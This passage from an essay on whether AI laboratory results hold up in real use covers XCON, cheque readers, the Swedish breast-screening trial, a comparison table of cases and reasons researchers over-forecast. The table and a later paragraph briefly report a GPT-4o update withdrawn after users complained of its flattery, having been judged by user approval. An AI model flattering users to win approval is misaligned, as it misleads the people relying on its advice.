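DEC planned a group of 12 people to maintain XCON, and the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. Polit, a DEC employee, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that by 1987 about half of XCON's rules were changing every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. The program still performed well, but it had become so hard to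 change that DEC was rewriting it in a new language.

Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a lecture page, gives the usual figures for XCON: 80,000 orders by 1986, accuracy of 95 to 98%, and savings of $25 million a year. The savings figure is an estimate because it depends on what DEC would have spent without XCON. But DEC kept paying for the program for years, which is better evidence of its value than a demonstration.

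McDermott thought he had also been lucky. His team almost started with the PDP-11, an older line of DEC computers with more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. If they had, he wrote, DEC would probably never have adopted XCON.

### Reading cheques

Banks used to employ clerks to type in the amount on every cheque. In the 1990s they began to use neural networks for part of this work. Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T described one such system in 1998:

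1. A program found the amount, in figures, on an image of the cheque.
2. It cut the writing into pieces in several different ways, because digits often touch and it is unclear where one ends.
3. A neural network scored each piece as a possible digit.
4. The program combined the scores to find the most likely amount and to estimate how likely it was to be right.
5. If that estimate was too low, a clerk read the cheque instead.

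Without the last step, even a very good network would have made too many mistakes. If it read each digit correctly 98% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all five digits of an amount right about 90% of the time ($0.98^5$), leaving a bank with about 100 wrong amounts in every 1,000 cheques.

LeCun and colleagues reported that their system read 82% of machine-printed business cheques correctly, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong. Suppose the network would have misread 100 of 1,000 cheques if it had to read them all. Rejecting 170 would then have avoided 90 of those errors, whereas rejecting 170 at random would have avoided only about 17. Rejection therefore works only if the network tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

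Where to set the threshold depends on costs. Let $h$ be the cost of having a clerk read a cheque, $k$ the cost of an error, and $p$ the probability that the network's reading is right. The bank should accept the reading when the expected cost of an error is less than the cost of a clerk, $(1-p)\,k < h$, which means

$$p > 1 - \frac{h}{k}.$$

If an error costs 20 times as much as a clerk's reading, the bank should accept only readings that are at least 95% likely to be right.

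If the machine costs $m$ per cheque, rejects a share $r$ and misreads a share $e$, the average cost is

$$C = m + r h + e k .$$

Suppose a clerk costs 1 unit per cheque, the machine costs 0.05 and an error costs 20. If the machine never rejects a cheque and misreads 10%, the average cost per cheque is 0.05 + 2.00 = 2.05 units, about twice the cost of using clerks for everything (ignoring their own mistakes). If the same machine rejects 17%, which clerks then read, and misreads 1%, the average cost falls to 0.05 + 0.17 + 0.20 = 0.42 units, less than half the cost of using clerks.

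LeCun and colleagues reported that banks considered a cheque reader worth buying if it could read half the cheques with less than 1% error. The target could be this modest because clerks were already reading cheques and could handle any the machine rejected. For the patients in Thailand whose retina photographs the software rejected, the old process could mean a trip to a distant hospital.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

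European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each woman's breast X-rays, but radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could take over some of the reading. According to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*, the software gave each set of X-rays a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

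ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that early results showed 44% less reading for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected. Neither figure proves that the new procedure is safe, because with only one radiologist reading most X-rays, some dangerous cancers might be missed even if more are detected overall.

The researchers therefore counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service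 epocrates, so the extra cancers detected at screening with AI did not come with more false alarms.

Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, and the new procedure met that standard. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* claims that AI also reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The rates do differ by 12%, but they correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. Chance alone would often produce a difference of 11 between counts of that size, so the trial supports non-inferiority much better than it supports a 12% reduction.

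The figures can also be combined. If $D$ is the number of cancers detected per 1,000 women and $I$ the number of interval cancers, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{D}{D+I}.$$

Ordinary reading had a sensitivity, $D / (D + I)$, of 73.8%, which with $I$ = 1.76 gives $D$ ≈ 5.0. The AI group detected 29% more, so its $D$ was about 6.4. With $I$ = 1.55, its sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%.

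Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists may have caught them usefully early, or some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, which doctors call *overdiagnosis*. The next rounds of screening should help settle this, because cancers found early should be missing from later rounds. ICT&health reports fewer aggressive and advanced interval cancers in the AI group, which is encouraging, but the numbers in these subgroups are small.

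A radiologist read every X-ray in the trial, so it did not test whether AI can replace radiologists. epocrates calls the procedure "AI-enabled single reading", which is a simplification because two radiologists read the X-rays with high risk scores. The trial was the only randomised trial of AI in breast screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Other countries have different equipment and less experienced readers, and would need to check the results for themselves.

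### The cases side by side

| Case | Laboratory measure | What changed in the field | How failure or success showed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1954 | About 60 prepared sentences | Unprepared texts, many more words | No useful unedited translation of general science by 1966 | Funding collapsed; neural systems now serve the public |
| SHRDLU | A prepared dialogue about toy blocks | Never used; wider subjects had no complete description | Researchers could not extend it | Systems trained on text took over |
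| MYCIN | Blind ratings of ten prescriptions | Slow typing; doctors content without it | Doctors never used it | EMYCIN, its general version, spread |
| Watson for Oncology | Agreement with doctors | Local guidelines and insurance | Agreement as low as 33%; reports of unsafe advice | IBM sold much of Watson Health |
| Driverless cars | A race on a closed course | Pedestrians and unusual vehicles | Missed forecasts; a death in Tempe | Waymo carries paying passengers in six areas |
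| Retina network | AUC of 0.99 on gradable photographs | Dim rooms, slow internet | Rejected photographs, extra referrals | Accuracy held up in 7,651 patients |
| COVID-19 X-ray models | AUC above 0.99 | Images from other sources | AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 | Little or no clinical use |
| Epic's sepsis model | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Timing and definition of sepsis | AUC of 0.63; one alarm in eight correct | The second version did better |
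| Medical chatbots | About 95% named a relevant condition | People described symptoms themselves | Under 34.5% of users named one | Google tested a chatbot that interviews patients |
| Coding agents | Automated tests | Maintainers' standards, time for review | Maintainers rejected about half of passing repairs | Newer agents do more; releases up 30% |
| GPT-4o update | Stored tests and users' ratings | Many more users, longer use | Complaints of flattery within days | OpenAI withdrew it |
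| XCON | 12 mistakes in 50 orders | New kinds of order, different needs | Reports on 40% of orders, then routine use | 6,200 rules and a rewrite |
| Cheque readers | Shares read, rejected and misread | Very little | Millions of cheques a day | Became ordinary bank equipment |
| Breast-screening AI | Detection on stored X-rays | Radiologists worked with it on new patients | 44% less reading, 29% more cancers found | Interval cancers no more common |

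The table suggests several explanations, but all of them have exceptions.

Who chose the test cases only partly separates the systems that transferred from the rest. Developers chose or wrote the material for the oldest failures. Garvin wrote dictionary entries to fit the sentences in the 1954 demonstration, but he couldn't choose the sentences that scientists would later want to read. Winograd prepared SHRDLU's dialogue line by line. DEC tested XCON, which did transfer, on its latest 50 orders, whatever they contained. But MYCIN did well on cases that an outside physician had picked, and doctors still never used it. The flattering version of GPT-4o also failed, although the people who tried it typed their own questions. Waymo, conversely, succeeded even though it chooses where its cars drive. It makes the same choice in testing and in service, so that choice doesn't make its tests misleading.

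**Control over the setting.** Several systems that transferred worked in settings that were controlled or varied little. XCON started with one model of computer, and DEC had a complete database of its parts made. Most cheques have the amount in roughly the same place. Waymo maps its streets and can suspend service in bad weather. The Thai clinics, by contrast, could not always darken a room. But a restricted setting is not always enough. MYCIN went unused, though its subject was as narrow as XCON's. Uber limited its test cars to a short loop, but they could still meet pedestrians away from crosswalks, whom its software handled worst. Control is not always necessary either, since public machine translation now works well enough for millions of people with hardly any restriction on what they type.

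**A person for the doubtful cases.** Clerks, technical editors, radiologists and Waymo's remote workers all deal with cases that the system can't settle or might get wrong. This is the only one of the five conditions that every clear success in the table meets, but several failures had a person in place too. Uber's operator was watching television. In the Oxford trial, members of the public had to judge a chatbot's suggestions without the medical knowledge to do so. Post-editors in the 1960s had to work through every sentence of a machine translation, so $r = 1$ in the cost formula above. The machine could then save money only if correcting its output was much cheaper than translating from scratch, and ALPAC found that it wasn't.

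A person helps an AI system if something directs their attention to the doubtful cases, they have the time and knowledge to judge them, and there are few enough of them. Waymo met these conditions on most days but not during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, when too many of its cars requested help at once.

**Measuring the outcome that matters.** The Swedish researchers waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. IBM's customers counted how often Watson agreed with their own doctors, and OpenAI counted approval from users who could not yet know whether the advice was good. Those weaker measures made Watson and the GPT-4o update look better than they were. But measuring the right outcome does not explain why a system works. METR measured what programmers wanted to know, the time to finish a task, and found that AI tools had slowed them down. DEC put XCON into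 use based on six experts' opinions of its diagrams, a weaker test than MYCIN's. That test was enough partly because a bad diagram would be obvious to anyone who tried to build the machine.

**The harm from rare errors.** The harm a system's errors can do seems to affect mainly how long transfer takes. A bank that misreads a cheque loses some money and has to apologize, while a car that misjudges a pedestrian can kill her. Yet driving and cancer screening are among the successes, and the failures include the translation systems of the 1960s, whose errors were seldom dangerous, and Anthropic's office shop, which lost money on errors that cost a few dollars each. DEC put XCON to work about a year after McDermott's first visit, while 13 years passed between the Urban Challenge and Waymo's first driverless service for the public.

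The cases also suggest that some systems transferred partly because someone kept paying to maintain them. DEC employed a group to revise XCON's rules, and Waymo keeps correcting its software. Nobody added new antibiotics to MYCIN, and Watson's trainers could not keep up with changes in cancer treatment. But companies don't maintain products that nobody uses, so continued funding can be a result of success as well as a cause.

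This evidence is weak because five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, more than twice the number of rows in the table. Someone who already knows the outcomes can nearly always find an explanation that fits so few cases. The conditions are more useful as questions to ask about a new system than as a formula for predicting its success.

### How cases get into the record

Most rows in the table describe failures or disappointments, but the table can't be used to estimate how common failure is. People write about Watson for Oncology because IBM advertised it widely and it then disappointed. A hospital program that does a dull job well attracts no investigation, and one that is quietly dropped after a three-month pilot may attract none either.

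Let $t$ be the true share of attempts that transfer, $s$ the chance that a success becomes a well-known case, and $f$ the chance that a failure does. The share of successes among well-known cases is

$$\frac{t s}{t s + (1-t) f}.$$

If 70% of attempts succeed but failures are ten times as likely to become well known, successes make up only 0.7 / (0.7 + 3.0), or 19%, of the well-known cases. If only 10% succeed but successes are ten times as likely to become well known, they make up 53%. The share of successes in a collection of well-known cases can therefore be much lower or much higher than the share among all attempts.

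Some collections have the opposite bias. In 1988, Edward Feigenbaum, Pamela McCorduck and Penny Nii published *The Rise of the Expert Company*, a book about businesses that had profited from expert systems. In *Book Reviews*, a set of reviews of the book, one reviewer warned of its "bias towards success stories". Another wrote that for every expert system dealing with real problems there were many that were "at best demonstrators", and admitted he had been tempted to write 50 instead of "many". He complained that the book contained nothing about what made the successful systems succeed.

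The same reviews show how hard it is to calculate even one company's rate. One quotes an executive at the chemical company Du Pont on its "seventy expert systems in routine use". Another says that Du Pont was reputed to have more than 200. The ratio of these figures, about a third, is not a reliable estimate of the share that came into regular use, because the figures may come from different dates or count different things, and neither includes projects abandoned before they produced a system.

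In *Tiger in a Cage*, Feigenbaum (1993) still described expert systems as enormously profitable, with success stories "repeated a thousandfold around the world". But he conceded that industry in general had adopted them slowly and cautiously, and that nobody understood why. He did not know whether the technology had hidden flaws or was just unusually hard to introduce. He knew most about the best-run companies, so their results could not show which explanation was right.

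Successes also drop out of the record when people stop calling them AI. McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field, called it an "odd paradox" that a technique becomes ordinary software once it works reliably, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Character recognition was once a central AI problem, but few people who deposit a cheque today would say they had used AI. The A* algorithm, which grew out of work on the robot Shakey, is now used in ordinary route-finding software for drivers. Reclassifying a technique is sometimes justified. Chess, for example, turned out to need less general intelligence than many researchers had assumed. But someone who searches for "AI" in old news reports will find many more announcements and failures than working systems such as cheque readers.

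### What would give a rate

To estimate how often laboratory results transfer, researchers would need a list of attempts drawn up before the outcomes were known. Medicine has similar lists in its clinical trial registers. Researchers describe a trial there before it starts, which makes it harder to hide one that goes badly. A register of AI projects would have to record at least the laboratory result, the intended users, the outcome that would count as success, and a date for checking it. It would also have to keep abandoned projects.

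Michael Roberts's review of COVID-19 models comes closest to this among the cases here. His group started from every paper it could find, not just famous ones, and judged none of 62 models potentially useful. If those 62 were a random sample of a larger group, the method Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths would give 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the models in that group were useful. That figure applies only to hurried work on one disease in one year. The reviewers also judged the models from papers and did not follow them in hospitals.

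A broader study need not be very large. With a random sample of $n$ attempts, the margin of error for a share near one half is about $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$. A sample of 96 gives a margin of 10 percentage points, and would give a better estimate of the overall rate than any number of famous cases. Researchers could sample from hospital purchasing records, research grants that promised a working system, or the US Food and Drug Administration's list of authorised AI medical devices. Each source omits some attempts. The FDA's list, for instance, leaves out devices whose makers gave up before applying.

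They would also have to decide how long to wait before judging whether a system had transferred. Machine translation had failed by 1966 and has since succeeded, although the systems that succeeded have almost nothing in common with the one from 1954. Driverless cars would have counted as a failure in 2019. A study could report the share of systems in regular use after two, five and ten years, separately for each field and level of risk. It would need cooperation from companies that gain little by registering a product that might fail.

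## Why researchers expect results to transfer

At a 1984 conference, Roger Schank of Yale University said his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." His remarks are in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of a panel on whether people expected too much of AI.

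Schank knew the field as well as anyone, so ignorance does not explain his mistake. Some writers think researchers reason badly from early successes, and others think funders reward optimism. Researchers may also be less optimistic than their most famous forecasts suggest.

### What one success is evidence of

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies that lead to overconfident forecasts. One is the assumption that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus called this the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that a monkey's first climb up a tree was progress towards the moon.

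A success should raise confidence only to the extent that it would have been unlikely otherwise. Let $S$ mean that a method will work at full scale and $D$ that its demonstration succeeded. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the demonstration:

$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(\text{not } S \mid D)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid \text{not } S)} .$$

Suppose a method has a 20% chance of working at full scale, and its demonstration would succeed 90% of the time if the method scales and 60% of the time if it doesn't. A successful demonstration then raises the chance that the method scales to about 27%. Garvin wrote dictionary entries for the 1954 translation program to fit his sentences, so the program would have handled them whether or not anyone could extend it. The demonstration was therefore almost certain to succeed even if the method didn't scale, and it should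 hardly have changed anyone's mind.

A person who can do one task often has related knowledge and skills. Brooks (2017) imagines someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park. We assume that this person also knows what shape a Frisbee is and whether one can eat it, because hardly anyone could name the game without knowing such things. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the same label without any of that knowledge. Brooks thinks people misjudge machines because they credit them with the competence a person would need for the same performance.

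This explains the mistakes of journalists and customers better than those of researchers, who know how their programs work. Winograd, for example, knew how carefully he had prepared SHRDLU's dialogue. Brooks's examples are also dated. Current models that can describe a photograph can usually answer his questions about Frisbees. He wrote that no program understood a page of code as well as a student after a month of classes, but coding agents now repair large projects. The inference still fails in some cases, however. A doctor who has passed a licensing exam can usually question a patient. The chatbots in the Oxford trial did well on exam questions but often failed to get the facts they needed from users.

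Dreyfus's warning about the first-step fallacy has a different weakness, which is that some early successes do lead to practical systems. The Urban Challenge led to Waymo through many of the same people and methods, while the 1954 translation program led to nothing in use today. The warning is a good reason not to be certain after an early success, but it doesn't help much in predicting which successes will lead to practical systems.

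### Names for programs and tests

Researchers may also mislead themselves with the names they choose. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) criticised programmers for naming parts of a program after the abilities they hope it will have, and called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed that the program understands, which is what they needed to prove. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince people that G0034 does some part of what understanding involves.

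Mitchell points out that researchers name benchmarks after human abilities. If the Stanford reading test had been called a text-finding test, fewer people would have concluded from a high score that computers could read better than humans. Brooks makes a similar complaint about "learn" and "play", which he calls suitcase words, Minsky's term for words that carry many meanings. People who play a game well can cope with a small change in its rules, but the programs that beat the world's best chess and Go players could not.

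The evidence that loose language leads researchers to expect transfer consists almost entirely of examples. A proper test would compare the forecasts of researchers who saw the same results under different names. McDermott cautioned that people in other fields probably have equally bad faults. If so, loose language cannot explain why AI in particular has disappointed people. It also does not fool everyone. For example, Herbert Simon, whose forecasts were among the boldest, was not misled by SHRDLU's use of the word "own".

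### Easy for people, hard for machines

Another of Mitchell's fallacies is the belief that whatever people find easy will be easy for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers like an adult, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is now known as *Moravec's paradox*. Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but could not draw a box around each cat in a photograph as well as people could until the 2010s.

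Moravec argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, and that people are unaware of the work their brains do. If he was right, a researcher who has automated the part that looks difficult will tend to underestimate how hard the rest is. MYCIN chose drugs about as well as specialists, but it accepted a sample of amniotic fluid from a male patient.

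In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Normal Tech, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. AI researchers talk about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines because these are interesting challenges, and about tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines because these make useful products. They seldom mention tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring an image's brightness, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

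An invented example shows how much the choice of which tasks to discuss could matter. In a set of 400 tasks, 100 are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for machines. If researchers discuss 90% of the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 10% of the rest, then 90% of the human-easy tasks they discuss will be hard for machines. They would see a strong paradox even though the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated in the full set.

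Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision, which people cited in support of Moravec's paradox until deep learning made it work well around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book. Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines outside closed domains such as chess.

His objections count against using the paradox to predict which tasks machines will master next. They are weaker against Erdil's more cautious version, which says that how hard a task is for humans is at best weakly related to how hard it is for machines. Even that version gives a reason to expect bad forecasts, because a researcher who judges the remaining work by how hard it feels will often be wrong.

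The other fallacy Mitchell describes, that intelligence is all in the brain and has little to do with the body, seems to explain the least here. XCON worked without a body, and language models have improved greatly since 2021 without one.

### The planning fallacy

Schank's ten-year estimate may have been an ordinary human mistake. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects have overrun. People usually base their forecasts on the steps they can foresee. Kahneman and Tversky called this the inside view, as opposed to the outside view, which is based on how long comparable projects took.

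In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes a group writing a school textbook on decision-making. Everyone in the group guessed that the work would take one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the group's expert on school curricula how similar groups had done. The expert had just made a guess in the same range as everyone else's, but he said that about 40% of those groups had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took another eight years, and the education ministry that had wanted it never used it.

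Experiments support the idea. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported in 1994 that psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took about 56. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

DEC's staff may have made this mistake when they expected XCON to soon get 90% of orders right. But the planning fallacy explains other AI forecasts less well. In Buehler's experiments, people who predicted how long someone else would take were too cautious. In METR's first trial, outside economists and machine-learning experts overestimated the time AI would save by even more than the programmers did. Something other than the planning fallacy must have misled these outsiders. Impressive benchmark scores plausibly did, though METR's trial did not test that.

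The usual remedy is to take the outside view, which means judging a project by the record of comparable ones. Kahneman's colleague could recall such a record from memory. But someone who wants to know how often AI projects succeed in use has mainly famous cases to go on.

### Competing for money

Competition can favour over-optimistic projects even if every researcher is honest. Suppose ten groups apply to build the same system. Each would really need ten years, and their honest estimates scatter around ten years with a standard deviation of two. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the shortest of the ten estimates will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too low:

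$$10 - 1.54 \times 2 \approx 6.9 \text{ years}.$$

If a funder always chooses the shortest estimate, its projects will overrun by about three years on average, even though the applicants as a group estimated correctly.

In *Comments on "The State of Technology in Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy, 1977), John McCarthy reviewed a survey of the field by Richard Duda and two of Shakey's builders, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael. Their list of achievements reminded him of a Western in which the villains shoot at a man's feet to make him dance, with one leap for each breakthrough. He wrote that researchers had come to describe their work this way through "survival of the fittest" among people competing for officials' favour. In his account, an official could read such a list between telephone calls, at thirty seconds a paragraph, and would spend at most another hour on it before deciding whether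 to fund the work.

According to McCarthy, the norm had become three breakthroughs per project per year. Projects that aimed only to discover facts were hard to fund, so each group tended to build a complete system, with an English-language interface and a component that explained its answers. He thought this made the research superficial, though he granted that it improved the demonstrations.

*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes Moravec's recollection that researchers had promised ARPA too much, delivered considerably less, and then felt unable to promise less in the next proposal than in the last. So they promised more, in what he called "a web of increasing exaggeration". In the 1970s ARPA cut some contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) notes that Patrick Winston of MIT similarly told *Fortune*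 in 1982 that researchers had been locked into "ever-increasing exaggeration" while money was scarce.

Even a sceptic may cite a convenient trend when raising money. Brooks recalls that when he ran a large laboratory at MIT, he showed sponsors how the music storage in a $400 iPod had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, an iPod in 2017 would have held about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year held 256. Growth had stopped once the device could hold most people's music, because few customers wanted more.

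### How promises bind

Sociologists of technology treat forecasts like these as promises. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente argued in the 1990s that once funders accept a promise, it becomes a requirement for researchers. Schank told the 1984 panel that because AI researchers had promised so much, some of them now had a duty to produce working systems. He worried that this would leave too few people working on the science.

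Garvey argues that researchers can raise money with a threat as well as with a promise. After ARPA's cuts, Edward Feigenbaum could no longer sell expert systems to the American government on their promise alone. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million plan for new computers and AI software. Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that the project might make Japan the world's dominant industrial power. The American government soon started its own ten-year programme, worth $1 billion. One participant at an American conference called it a success already because "we've got the money". Britain and the European Community followed with large programmes.

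Garvey also claims that Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell persuaded ARPA to fund AI with a set of bold predictions in 1957. The dates fit, but there is good reason to doubt the claim. J. C. R. Licklider, who headed ARPA's computing office when it opened in 1962, had published a much more cautious forecast in 1960. In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, he expected people and computers to work as partners for perhaps fifteen years before machines could do much thinking alone, and added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Licklider evidently did not need to believe that thinking machines were ten years away to become ARPA's main early sponsor of AI.

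Researchers and companies did not always exaggerate. Vaux (1999), in *Social and Epistemological Bases of Technology Transfer*, studied how companies sold AI and found that their marketing had always included disclaimers of hype, more so than hype itself. However, a company that warns customers about its rivals' exaggeration may be trying to make its own claims more credible.

### Benchmarks and publication

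A benchmark gives researchers something definite to publish. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that much AI hype begins in research, before journalists or advertisers become involved. Researchers compete on datasets that may lack *construct validity*, meaning that they may not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. Researchers still describe a high score as if it showed the general ability. Expectations of quick results add to the pressure, in what Steve Rayner called the "novelty trap", which rewards people for exaggerating how new their work is and playing down doubts about its safety. In one extreme case, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, for what Thais says were marketing purposes.

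This account explains well why benchmark results so far outnumber trials in real use, but it doesn't show that researchers believe their own claims. A researcher can publish a high score because journals and conferences favor high scores, while privately doubting that the system is useful.

Thais defines hype as any claim about AI without rigorous support from experiment or theory. This definition would cover nearly every forecast, including pessimistic ones. Thais's paper also describes safe driverless cars as still some way off, although Waymo had opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix more than three years earlier.

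### One step away from the work

Some of the most confident people in these cases did not build the systems. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a similar pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance. Engineers who worked on the guidance systems knew the assumptions behind the official accuracy figures, and many had doubts. Managers and officials who were committed to the missiles but did not work on guidance had fewer doubts. People who opposed the missiles, or preferred bombers, had the most. MacKenzie called the low level of doubt among the managers and officials the *certainty trough*.

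The pattern fits Watson for Oncology. Mitchell quotes an IBM executive who said that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds, while Mark Kris, who was training the system, said it could not keep up with changes in lung cancer treatment. The pattern also fits the 1954 translation project. Dostert, who organised the project, made much bolder claims than Garvin, who wrote its rules.

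But these examples are easy to pick with hindsight, and MacKenzie was not studying AI. Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, is a clear exception, because he was more confident than most people who had only read about them.

### Simon's predictions

On 14 November 1957, Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the speech with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", then made four predictions for the next ten years. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces the one about chess, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the one about psychology.

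| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Missed; a program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but people had posed it in the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | Missed; in the 1990s some listeners mistook a program's imitations of Bach for the real thing |
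| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | Missed; computer models became one method among several |

The mathematician Richard Bellman immediately objected to Simon and Newell's forecasts. His *Letter to the Editor* (1958) proposed a "Principle of Optimism", under which would-be prophets should never make negative predictions. Simon and Newell thought he was calling their forecasts incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. According to Garvey, they replied that responsible scientists had a duty to alert people to important developments that might be only ten years away.

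Garvey counts Deep Blue's victory as the fulfilment of Simon's chess promise, forty years later. Simon was right that a computer would become the best player, but wrong about when and how. He expected progress to come from heuristics like those a human player uses, and hoped the same approach would solve many other problems. Much of Deep Blue's strength came from very fast search on special-purpose chess hardware, which was of little use for anything else.

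The timing of a prediction matters too. A company that planned in 1957 for the machines predicted for 1967 would have lost its money, even if every prediction had eventually come true. Forecasters are safest from being late when they give no useful date. By 1977, McCarthy was saying that human-level AI would take between five and 500 years.

### A defence of optimism

Drew McDermott criticized AI research, but he thought researchers were right to be proud of their willingness to explore weird ideas, because that was the only way to make progress. In 1963, the mathematician Claude Shannon, quoted by Muehlhauser, compared the field to drilling for oil in unexplored territory, with many dry holes and a few gushers.

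Neural networks are the best example of researchers expecting results to transfer on rather thin evidence. In the 1980s and 1990s, the networks worked only on fairly simple problems, and other AI methods also had a poor reputation. When Melanie Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. The systems that now translate languages and read medical images depend on the work of the researchers who carried on with neural networks.

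This is a good reason to attempt unlikely projects, but not to predict that they will succeed. If a project costs $1 million and has a 2% chance of producing something worth $100 million, its expected value is $2 million, so a funder could sensibly pay for it even if everyone involved said it would probably fail. But people may find it hard to spend ten years on something they expect to fail, and a funder who wants three breakthroughs a year is unlikely to accept a 2% chance of one. Researchers may therefore need some optimism to keep going, and more to win funding.

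A similar reply applies to the argument that all sciences simplify. Minsky and Papert's engineer was right to begin without friction, and a simple model can support forecasts about a frictionless world. But researchers go wrong when they use that model to predict when the real machine will be built.

### Are researchers too optimistic?

Simon's predictions are famous partly because they were so bold. Muehlhauser, then working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, read many early forecasts in their original context. He concluded that researchers were too optimistic between 1956 and about 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate how optimistic they were.

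Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Mitchell quotes this as an example of overconfidence. In the original, Simon added that people would keep an advantage in work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services. The first of these sounds much like Moravec's paradox, which came almost thirty years later. Simon was still far too optimistic about what machines could do by 1980, but he did not expect them to take over every job.

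Another well-known forecast may have been invented. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. The article also misspelled Shakey's name and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, although it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

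Surveys are better evidence than famous quotations. In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later. Those who said within 20 years were wrong, but they were a minority. Muehlhauser also points out that most early papers on AI contained no forecast, and that doubters may have had less reason to publish one.

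In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made, and experts' forecasts looked much like everyone else's. Muehlhauser studied 65 forecasts from a later version of the same collection and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from such a narrow sample, though the similarity between experts' forecasts and other people's is often taken as proof that experts know no more than anyone else.

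### Forecasts of scores and forecasts of use

Forecasts of human-level AI are also weak evidence of whether researchers expect too much of a particular laboratory result. That is easier to judge when forecasts of test scores are kept separate from forecasts of what happens when people use a system.

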